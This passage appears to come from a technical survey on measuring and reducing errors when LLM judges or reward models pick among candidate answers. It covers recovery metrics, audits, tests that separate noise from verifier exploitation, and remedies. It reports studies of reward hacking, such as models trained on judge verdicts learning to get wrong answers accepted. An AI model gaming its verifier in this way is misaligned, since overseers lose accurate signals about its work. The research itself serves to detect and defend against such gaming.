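A low recovery may also reflect how someone asks the judge for its opinion. Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-5 either score each answer separately or say which of the two was better. The direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the comparison nearly always produced a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart, but its scores were too coarse to show it. (Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of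 the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.)

This result applies to choosing between two answers, and it did not hold for four. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, recovery was 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% for GPT-5, compared with 26.2% and 79.8% when the judges scored each answer separately. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are a good reason to measure recovery with the n and selection rule that the system will use.

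### Selection error and the signed gap

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that need no sampling from a model. One is selection error, the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two answers of different quality higher, with a tie counting as half. For right and wrong answers to one question, selection error equals one minus the area under the ROC curve, which makes it 1/3 in the pens problem.

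The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. It is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one. In the pens problem the average score is 0.50 and 40% of the answers are correct, so the signed gap is +0.10.

Measuring these usually requires labels that may themselves be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by working with small programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions on the basis of ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. An explanation of a decision cites some features, and its true score depends on whether it cites the ones that mattered and leaves out the rest. They then scored prepared explanations with deliberately flawed verifiers:

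| What the verifier checks | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 |
| Whether the relevant features are cited, ignoring irrelevant ones | 0.132 |
| The true score, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 |
| The true score, but under a policy with an important rule missing | 0.042 |

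Checking only the decision is no better than chance, because good and bad explanations mostly state the same decision. The sufficiency proxy in the second row goes wrong because an explanation that cites all ten features always passes, however much of it is padding. The missing rule changed a tenth of all decisions but caused few ranking errors. In a separate audit, a model judge had a selection error of 0.090 and a signed gap of −0.067, so its scores were slightly too low but mostly in the right order.

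Shifting every score by the same amount does not change which output scores highest, but it matters when the system uses a fixed threshold or when someone reads the winning score as a probability of being correct.

A low selection error doesn't guarantee good selection either. It weights every pair equally, so a rare wrong answer that outranks everything, like the one in the toy case, barely raises it. The number of correct candidates matters too. In Guan and Du's tournaments on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-5.2, a correct candidate beat a wrong one 78% of the time. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, it has to win four rounds, which would happen 38% of the time if the results were independent and it won each round at that rate.

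### When the verifier solves the question itself

A verifier can raise accuracy by solving the question itself and then picking the candidate that matches its answer. The gain is real, but the user could have asked the verifier directly. To control for this, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) proposes the Selection Increment, which is the verifier's accuracy when choosing among candidates minus its accuracy when answering the same questions without them.

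In the experiments, Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight candidate answers to each multiple-choice question about a video, and a second model watched the video and chose one. On the benchmark TempCompass, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was 7.9 points more accurate as a verifier than a majority vote, but its Selection Increment was −1.1 points. This means it would have done slightly better without seeing any candidates.

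A large Selection Increment doesn't show that a verifier is good. The table compares two verifiers on the same candidates for Video-Holmes, a benchmark of six-option questions. The recoveries use a random-choice accuracy of 55.6% and a coverage of 78.8%.

| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when selecting | Selection Increment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 points | −16% |
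| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 points | 28% |

Phi gained the most from the candidates because it answered so poorly on its own. It still scored lower than a random choice among them, and 7.1 points lower than a majority vote. Recovery measures whether there is a gain, and the Selection Increment can be used to find where that gain comes from.

It is also worth checking that the verifier chose one of the candidates, because some verifiers in this study gave answers that no candidate had proposed. A weak verifier did this in up to about 13% of cases. The usual scoring gives credit for these answers when they are correct. When only the candidates' answers counted, the best verifier's advantage over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

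### Wrong answers unlike the real ones

A test of a verifier also needs realistic wrong answers. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested video verifiers on two kinds: false denials that an event in the video happened, and answers that included the event but got a detail wrong, such as describing some jars as fully visible when they were partly hidden.

The verifier that looked best depended on the type of wrong answer used. InternVL3.5-38B did best when the wrong answers were denials, partly because it could reject most of them without the video. Qwen3-VL-32B usually did best when the wrong answers changed a detail. Choosing the verifier by its performance on denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 15.3).

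Weng and Huang examined 100 real wrong answers from another model and found 73 errors of detail and 3 denials. Among five answers from that model, a random choice was right about 43% of the time, and coverage was about 72%. InternVL's choices were right 48% of the time and Qwen's 53%, so they recovered about 17% and 35% of the gap between random choice and coverage. A developer who relied on the unsuitable test would thus have chosen InternVL and got about half the improvement that Qwen gave.

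Using real wrong answers from easy questions can also mislead. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model judge rank candidate answers to 15,336 reasoning questions. The judge ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably on questions the generator often got right, and it did worse than chance on the questions with the fewest correct answers.

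The pattern remained when every pool contained two correct and six wrong candidates, so it did not arise just because the judge saw fewer correct answers. The wrong answers to hard questions seem to be more convincing, or the correct ones less so. Changing the generator also changed the pattern. An audit should therefore use the generator that will supply the candidates, and include enough of the hard questions on which selection can improve accuracy most.

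### A minimal audit

A basic audit needs a few hundred questions like those the system will be used on. The generator writes N candidates (say, 50) for each question, with the same prompt and temperature as in normal use. The verifier scores every candidate, and a trusted check labels each one correct or wrong. If the answers are short, the check only has to label each distinct answer to a question once.

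This one pool gives results for every n up to N, with no further sampling. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 if b is larger than a. Rank a question's candidates from the highest score to the lowest, breaking ties at random. In a random subset of n candidates, the one ranked j-th wins with probability

C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n),

because all the others must come from below it. Adding this up over the correct candidates gives shipped accuracy. If c of the N candidates are correct, then

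coverage at n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n).

Galanti and colleagues use the same approach, with 50 stored programs per task. Applied to the five candidates in the pens problem, it gives:

| n | Random choice | Shipped accuracy | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −33% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −67% |

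Recovery over many questions should be calculated by averaging first and then dividing. If a question's candidates are all correct or all wrong, selection cannot improve accuracy, and the question's own recovery is zero divided by zero. Such questions still belong in the accuracy and coverage figures.

Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole questions, each with all its candidates. Candidates for the same question resemble each other, so treating 300 questions with 50 candidates each as 15,000 independent observations would make the intervals far too narrow. The usual method is to draw a new set of questions at random with replacement, recalculate recovery, and repeat a thousand times or more. A comparison of two verifiers should use the same questions for both in each draw.

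Landesberg's results suggest how many questions this takes. The 95% interval for recovery was 18.8% to 23.2% with labels for all 5,000 prompts, and 17.3% to 29.1% with labels for a tenth of them. A few hundred questions are therefore enough to distinguish a poor verifier from a good one, but not to distinguish two similar ones. A pilot with 24 prompts produced a recovery of 2.2%, but a sample that small provides very little evidence by itself.

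The audit measures the loss but doesn't show whether noise or a feature the verifier favours causes it. Its results can't reliably be extrapolated to n above N, because accuracy at small n does not determine accuracy at large n. Estimates for n close to N are also uncertain, because at n = N each question provides only one pool and one winner.

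## Telling random error from exploitation

What can reduce the selection loss depends on its cause. A shipped wrong answer can owe its high score to any of four causes:

- Per-call noise: another call to the verifier would give the same text a different score.
- A stable one-off error: the verifier overrates this text on every call, but the texts it overrates have nothing in common.
- A favoured feature: the verifier overrates this text because of a property that other wrong answers can share.
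- A hard question: the verifier cannot tell right from wrong on this question and gives high scores to many wrong answers to it.

An error counts as verifier exploitation only when it comes from a feature the verifier favours. Six tests help separate this cause from others, and all of them need some information about correctness besides the verifier's scores.

### What scores alone cannot show

A reward model's scores alone don't show which answer is correct. In the pens problem, the reward model gave 0.83 to the answer 46 and 0.71 to the answer 18, although 46 was wrong.

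*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. It compares a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training produces the same record, including every prompt, response and verdict, and even the model's parameters and gradients. An alarm based only on this record goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to locate them, because any given accepted response could be correct or wrong without changing the record.

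The verifier is assumed to accept every correct response. The same reasoning applies to selection, where the record consists of candidates and scores, because a verifier's score depends on the text, not on whether it is true.

However, the proof considers the worst case. It allows any labelling of the accepted responses, including one in which 18 and 46 are both correct. In practice, if a verifier accepts both, we know without a label that it has made a mistake, but we need a label to find out which of the two is wrong.

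Statistics that seem to describe a judge can have the same limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a measure of internal consistency from educational testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked a set of responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected which responses were in the set, so it could not show how often the judge was wrong.

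Most of the tests for telling random error from exploitation start from a collection of wrong answers that the system returned. An audit finds them by checking the system's answers against trusted labels. If the system returns a correct answer to 80% of questions, an audit of 300 questions will find about 60 wrong answers.

### 1. Score the shipped answers again

Suppose wrong answers to a set of questions score 0.4 on average, and the ones that the system shipped scored 0.9. If a fresh call gives the shipped ones an average of 0.5, most of their advantage was luck. If it gives them 0.85, the verifier consistently overrates them. The share of the lead that survives is

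(fresh score − average) / (original score − average),

which is 20% in the first case and 90% in the second. This is regression to the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, the surviving share estimates how much of the variation among wrong answers would recur on another call.

The fresh call must use the same prompt and settings as the original call. The new average must exclude the original score, because selection has inflated it. The average for comparison should come from wrong answers to the same questions. Rescoring some wrong candidates that the system did not return also helps, because their average should stay the same unless the verifier itself has changed.

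Such changes are common with company-hosted judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 2,377 student essays. All five model version changes in the study shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after a change was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

One fresh score is weak evidence about one answer, so the test needs to average fresh scores over many answers. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* used the same idea to check whether rewritten instructions had improved a system. Testing the old and new instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

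Judges differ in how much their scores vary between calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses to 29 tasks 50 times each. Variation between repeated scores made up 44.7% of the total variance. Nearly all the responses were good, averaging over 9 out of 10, so that share would probably be lower in a pool of right and wrong answers. Yagubyan attributes the other 55.3% to differences in quality, but it would also include any error a judge repeats from call to call.

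Sunkavalli found that one or two calls per essay were enough for a judge to reproduce its own scores well, but the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Averaging more calls made the scores steadier but not more accurate.

This test doesn't work with a deterministic verifier. Unit tests and most reward models return the same result every time, so the surviving share is 100% whether the error is a one-off or comes from a favoured feature. Judges at temperature zero are close to deterministic. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average share of comparisons that went against a judge's usual verdict fell at temperature zero from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

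Rewording the judge's prompt brings some variation back, and in Yagubyan's data it changed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases. But a judge with a reworded prompt is a different verifier, so an error that disappears under the new wording may still be a stable error of the original verifier.

### 2. Count a suspected feature

If the verifier's errors are random, each wrong answer to a question is equally likely to be selected. A feature should then be about as common in the selected wrong answers as in all wrong answers to the same questions. If it is clearly more common, selection favours the feature or something correlated with it.

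Suppose the suspected feature is the phrase "let me verify". Of the 60 shipped wrong answers in the audit, 40 are answers to hard questions, where 30% of wrong candidates contain the phrase. The other 20 are answers to easier questions, where 5% do. Without any favouritism, the expected number of shipped wrong answers with the phrase is

40 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05 = 13.

Suppose the actual number is 24. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference. For each of the 60 questions, a program picks a wrong candidate at random in place of the shipped one, then counts how many picks contain the phrase. It repeats this 10,000 times. With these figures, only about 6 of the 10,000 counts would reach 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

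Comparing answers within the same question matters because the model uses the phrase more on hard questions, where the system also fails most. The phrase occurs in 40% of the shipped wrong answers, against 22% expected for their mix of questions, so the true excess is less than twofold. If most questions in the audit are easy, the phrase might occur in only 13% of all wrong candidates, and a comparison that ignored the questions would show about a threefold excess. The same comparison would show an excess, 22% against 13%, even for a verifier with purely random errors.

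Two published methods are similar. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) examines a reward model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. It uses sparse autoencoders to break down the model's internal activity into many separate features, then runs a t-test on each feature to compare wrong steps that received high rewards with all other steps. *IR³* (2026) scores how unusually strong each feature is in known examples of reward hacking.

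These methods can find features that nobody thought of in advance. But in a comparison of highly rewarded wrong steps with all other steps, a feature could stand out either because it raises the reward model's score or because wrong steps tend to have it. Comparing wrong answers only with other wrong answers avoids this problem.

The count can only test features that someone has named or extracted. Testing many features also produces false alarms, about five in every 100 at the usual 5% level. Engineers can guard against these by searching for features in half of the questions and testing them on the other half. Even a real excess may be due to something else that occurs with the feature. For example, if answers with the phrase are also longer, the verifier may favour the length.

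### 3. Change the feature and keep the content

An experiment can separate the effect of the phrase on the score from the effect of length. The experimenter adds or removes one feature of an answer, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the change in score. A short script can make these edits for a phrase or a format. Changing the order of the candidates is even easier if the verifier sees several at once. *Selecting or Solving?* found that weak verifiers of answers about videos relied on an answer's position instead of the video.

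To change a feature such as tone or level of detail, a language model has to rewrite the text, and it may make other changes too, such as correcting a typo or smoothing the sentences. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, the second puts it back, and the method compares the two rewrites.

Suppose an answer in full sentences scores 0.80, a rewrite in note form scores 0.55, and a second rewrite, back into full sentences, scores 0.70. Comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of full sentences at 0.15. Comparing the original answer with the note-form rewrite would give 0.25, but 0.10 of that comes from the rewriting itself.

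The second rewrite also helps with shipped answers. Comparing an edited version with the original winning score would make regression to the mean look like an effect of the feature, so both versions need fresh scores.

A neutral rewrite, which keeps the suspected feature, also helps to identify one-off errors. If the verifier overrates one exact wording, almost any rewrite should remove the advantage, but if it favours the feature, the advantage should shrink only when a rewrite removes the feature.

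A change in score doesn't by itself show exploitation, because a feature that adds 0.02 may never change which answer is selected. The next step is to rerun the selection with the feature removed from every candidate, then count how many of the 60 wrong answers are no longer selected and how often a correct answer replaces them. This shows how much the feature lowers accuracy, to the extent that the edits change nothing else.

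Two versions of an answer that are meant to differ in only one attribute often differ in others too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that producing an ideal counterfactual, in which only one attribute changes, is intractable, and uses a language model to approximate it. Rewriting twice, so that both of the compared texts are rewrites, cancels a side effect only if both rewrites have it. Some features also can't be removed without changing the content. For example, if an answer persuades a judge because its wrong derivation looks natural, removing that derivation produces a different answer.

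General rephrasing gives a cruder signal. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, trained against a reward model for reasoning steps, lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased. Much of the gain therefore depended on the wording, but the drop alone doesn't show which part of the wording mattered.

### 4. Ask a second verifier

If the first verifier selected wrong answers because of random or one-off errors, a second verifier should accept those answers about as often as it accepts other wrong answers to the same questions. If it accepts 55% of the selected wrong answers and 20% of the others, something about the selected answers misleads both verifiers.

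A judge's leniency depends heavily on its prompt, so its acceptance rate alone means very little and the comparison with other wrong answers is necessary. Zhou had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same programs under two prompts and select one of 16 for each problem. The judge's pass rate for the selected programs was 11 percentage points below their true pass rate with the strict prompt and 72 points above it with the lenient one.

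Verifiers from different companies can still share blind spots. In the experiment where Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts, other judges also became more likely to accept its wrong answers, although they had no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
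| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The increase was 26 points for the model's own verdicts but only 9 for Llama's. So only part of what the model learned also influenced the other judges, while the rest mainly influenced its own judgement.

After training, all three model families accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts had been independent. The excess is real but modest, and most of the unanimous mistakes follow from each judge's own leniency. The dependence was stronger for programs from a model without this training, a setting closer to best-of-n selection. There, three judges all accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent verdicts.

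Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses such dependence as a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges from seven model families classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges' votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

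Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli ran another permutation test, dividing the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and shuffling each judge's errors within each group. This kept the link between errors and difficulty but broke any other link between judges. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the original 0.39. The pairs may still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reflect. Classifying sentences is also a different task from checking answers, although Kohli found a similar number, 2.0, when the judges compared pairs of responses.

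This test is therefore easier to interpret when the second verifier rejects the selected answers. A rejection shows that the error is specific to the first verifier, but not whether it is noise, a one-off mistake or a systematic preference. If the second verifier accepts the answers, they may have a feature that both verifiers favour, or the question may be too hard for both. Several more verifiers would add little, because their judgments are far from independent.

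### 5. Make the judge answer first

Seeing a candidate may sway even a judge that could have solved the question itself. To test for this, the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's and accepts only if the two match.

Zhou derives a limit on the false-positive rate of such a judge. Suppose the candidate's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, so its own answer must be wrong too. Acceptance therefore cannot be more frequent than failure to solve the question:

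FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy.

Here, solve accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the questions the candidate got wrong. The limit is usually loose, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the candidate.

If the candidate doesn't influence the judge's own answer, solve accuracy can be measured without showing the judge any candidates, and the limit can then be used as a test. If a judge instructed to solve and compare has a false-positive rate above the limit, either the candidate influenced its answer or the judge didn't follow the instruction.

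Zhou applied the test to Qwen3-4B, which solved 93% of the school-level problems by itself, so the limit is about 7%. The judge assessed answers from a model trained on the judge's verdicts. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when prompted to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first, with the candidate still in view.

The judge's 7% failure rate comes from all the questions, and the ones with wrong candidates may be harder. But about 70% of the candidates were wrong, so even if all the failures fell on those questions, the limit would be only 10%. The audit covered only 128 questions. On the full set of 1,319, a version of the judge that never saw the candidate accepted 1.0% to 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

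For a shipped wrong answer, the test works best combined with a second ordinary call to the judge. If the ordinary call rejects the answer, the original error was probably noise. If ordinary calls keep accepting the answer but the judge rejects it after solving the question correctly, the candidate's text misled the judge. If the judge's own answer is wrong, the question is too hard for the judge.

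A comparison between an ordinary judge and one that solves the problem without seeing the candidate should allow both the same amount of reasoning. In Zhou's repetition with a Gemma model, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (the units of text that models process), while the other could write up to 2,048. The false-positive rate for wrong answers fell from over 60% with the ordinary judge to 1% or less with the other, but some of that improvement may come from the longer reasoning.

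The test also needs a judge that can solve the question. When Zhou applied the rule to best-of-16 selection of programs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap rose from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Programs also have no single final answer to match, so the simple limit doesn't apply to them directly. The test can't be used with reward models or unit tests, because they don't produce answers of their own.

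### 6. Compare with a reference panel

Some tasks have no final answer to check. For a medical question, a verifier may instead use a rubric, which lists criteria such as whether the response mentions a particular side effect. A panel of stronger judges can then replace the trusted check.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a panel to track verifier errors during training. One verifier supplied the reward, and every 25 training steps GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses. The paper's exploitation rate covers only newly credited criteria, which the verifier counts as satisfied now but did not at the previous check. It is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges reject.

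With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

The exploitation rate also counts random errors. If a verifier's verdicts fluctuate, it will newly credit some criteria even when the responses have not changed. Once real progress slows, these errors make up a larger share of newly credited criteria, so random error alone could make the rate rise.

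The rewards are better evidence. If a verifier's errors are random and its error rates stay fixed, its average reward can rise only if the responses improve. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's assessment levelled off, so the verifier must have been accepting a growing share of unmet criteria. The model also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on a separate medical benchmark. This is good evidence of systematic error, but it comes from training, where the model can learn to produce more of what the verifier accepts.

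Best-of-n has no training steps to compare, but the same measure can be adapted. The panel can check the criteria credited in the selected answers and those credited in randomly chosen candidates. A higher rejection rate among the selected answers shows that selection favors answers with false credits. Random errors also produce this difference, because an answer that receives several false credits by luck is more likely to win. The panel's rejections therefore also need to be checked for recurring mistakes.

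Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36%, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the verifier accepted a loose match, such as a related concept. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. Types this broad could also include random errors, so the feature count is worth using to check whether any type is more common in shipped answers than in other answers with false credits.

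The panel members are themselves models. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but they can share blind spots. A credit is counted as false only if all three members reject it, so the measure misses every error that even one of them accepts. The measure also doesn't test the rubric itself. Even with the strong verifier, judges who assessed the responses without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

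### Reading the six tests together

The table gives the expected result of each test if a single cause produced all the shipped errors. Real collections usually contain errors from more than one cause, so their results will fall between those in the table.

| Test | Per-call noise | Stable one-off error | Favoured feature | Hard questions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score again | falls towards the average | stays high | stays high | stays high, like other wrong answers to the question | follows from the definitions |
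| 2. Count the feature | no excess | no excess | excess | no excess within questions | follows from the definitions, with published relatives |
| 3. Edit the text | no difference between fresh scores | falls after almost any rewrite | falls when the feature goes | little change | published |
| 4. Second verifier | accepts at its usual rate for the question | accepts at its usual rate for the question | accepts more often, if it shares the preference | accepts many wrong answers to the question | published |
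| 5. Answer first | rejects, as does an ordinary second call | rejects, although ordinary calls accept | rejects, although ordinary calls accept | the judge's own answer is often wrong | published |
| 6. Reference panel | rejects, with no recurring mistake | rejects, with no recurring mistake | rejects, with a recurring mistake | may split or accept | published for training, adapted here |

"Published" means researchers have used the method on language models, though not necessarily to separate these four causes. The third test's neutral rewrite and the fourth test's comparison with other wrong answers also follow from the definitions.

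No single test separates all four causes. Scoring again takes little effort and identifies noise. Only the feature count and the edits can tie errors to a particular feature. If the scores stay high but no feature shows an excess, the errors may be isolated or may share a feature that nobody has tested.

The table omits the curve of accuracy against n because the curve cannot distinguish a verifier that favours a feature from one that errs at random. In the earlier comparison, which used accept/reject verdicts, the random verifier and the one that favours "let me verify" had identical curves when their error rates were equal on every question.

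The same holds for graded scores if, on each question, the random verifier draws its scores for correct and wrong answers from the same two distributions as the other verifier. Iyengar's formula for the top-score rule depends only on the solve rate and these distributions, so even a decline at large n would look the same. Scoring the selected wrong answers again would distinguish the two verifiers, but drawing more candidates would not, however many were drawn.

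## Which remedies work against which failure

Once tests like the six above have suggested why a system ships wrong answers, its developers have to choose a remedy. Asking a judge several times removes much of its random error but can strengthen a bias toward certain wrong answers. Changing the selection rule can limit the damage from such a bias, but it often makes selection somewhat worse on questions where the scores were reliable. Neither remedy helps when every candidate is wrong.

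### Asking the same verifier again

The simplest way to combine several judge calls is to accept a candidate if most of them accept it. A majority of three cuts a 10% chance of accepting a wrong answer to 2.8%. But if the judge accepts a certain wrong answer on 75% of calls, a majority of three accepts it 84% of the time and a majority of nine 95%. As calls are added, the vote converges on the verdict the judge gives most often for that candidate, whether or not it is correct.

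Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and of wrong candidates that a majority of k calls accepts. In the odds formula given earlier, T_k / F_k then replaces TPR / FPR. As Iyengar shows, k calls therefore give a lower precision ceiling than one call exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

which means that voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

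For example, suppose 40% of candidates are correct, and the judge always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the rest. Among the wrong candidates, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single call then accepts 47% of the wrong candidates, and the ceiling is 0.56. A majority vote over very many calls accepts 60% of them, and the ceiling falls to 0.50. But if the judge instead accepted each correct candidate on 60% of calls, voting would raise the share of correct candidates accepted from 60% to 100%. The ceiling would then rise from 0.46 to 0.53, even though more wrong candidates would be accepted.

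Iyengar measured both cases with stored verdicts from eight model judges. On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers, a factor of 1.05, and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, a factor of 1.03. The judges therefore met the condition, but the effect was small. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, its average stayed at about 0.72, and shipped accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, voting multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and by 1.07 for correct ones. Shipped accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

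Each simulated call went to one of the eight judges at random, so the votes averaged out disagreements between judges as well as noise. Asking a single judge nine times would probably help less, because the same preferences would affect every vote.

Extra verifier calls also use compute that could generate more candidates. When a call took as much compute as generating a candidate, always making nine calls on GPQA left accuracy 3.8 points below the best split of the same budget, and always making one call left it 2.6 points below.

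A stricter acceptance threshold needs no extra calls, but the right threshold depends on n. On real software issues, Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. It came within 0.3 points of the best choice on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short.

The threshold also needs to be reset when the generator changes. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine did.

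### Combining different verifiers

A second verifier can correct mistakes that the first one repeats on every call. More accurate verifiers should get more weight, but measuring accuracy directly takes many labelled answers. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen estimate the weights from how often the verifiers agree.

Weaver first turns all scores into accept/reject verdicts, using labels for 1% of the data to set the thresholds. It drops some verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, and which ones it drops depends on how hard the questions are. It then estimates each remaining verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates from how the verifiers agree with one another, and combines the verdicts into a probability that each candidate is correct.

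Three verifiers are enough to see why agreement reveals accuracy. For each verifier, let d be its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, and let q be the share of candidates that are correct. If the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether a candidate is correct, the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers 1 and 2 is

C12 = q(1 − q) · d1 · d2.

Good verifiers agree more often than chance because both respond to correctness. The three covariances between three verifiers then determine the quality of each one, for example

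q(1 − q) · d1² = C12 · C13 / C23.

Suppose half of the candidates are correct and each of the three verifiers accepts 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then d is 0.4 for each verifier, and the covariance between any two of them is 0.04. Now suppose verifiers 1 and 2 favour the same feature, which leaves their error rates unchanged but doubles the covariance between them to 0.08. The formula then overestimates d for these two, at 0.57, and underestimates it for the third, at 0.28, although all three are equally accurate.

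A mistake that all the verifiers share is worse still, because a wrong answer they all accept gets a high combined score whatever the weights. Shared mistakes are frequent. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight judges, whereas at most about 16% would have passed that many if the judges had made independent errors at the same average false-positive rate.

Even so, Weaver's reported gains are large. With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA-Diamond, the first candidate was correct 42.9% of the time, majority voting 45.5% and Weaver's selection 72.1%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, was 82.8%. If the first candidate stands in for a random choice, Weaver closed about 73% of the gap between random choice and coverage. Its more than 30 verifiers were individually right only 43% to 62% of the time, but when at least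 20 of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

The gain may not carry over to other settings. In Iyengar's GPQA test, choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score was less accurate than using a single judge call. That test used different questions and a different generator, so it doesn't contradict the original result, but it is a good reason to test the combination on one's own candidates.

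Weaver runs more than 30 models on every candidate, which takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict its scores. The smaller model kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by 99.97%. Because it learns from the verifiers' combined scores, it will also tend to learn the mistakes they share.

### Using a verifier from another model family

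One way to avoid shared errors is to choose a verifier unlike the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, comparing models that checked their own answers, answers from their own family, and answers from another family.

Verifier gain, the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy, measures the benefit of verification. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. Among 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers whose own solutions were more similar to the generator's accepted more wrong answers and had lower gain.

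A preference for familiar reasoning would explain the small gains from self-checking, but they may have another cause. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that has already checked its work has less to gain from checking it again.

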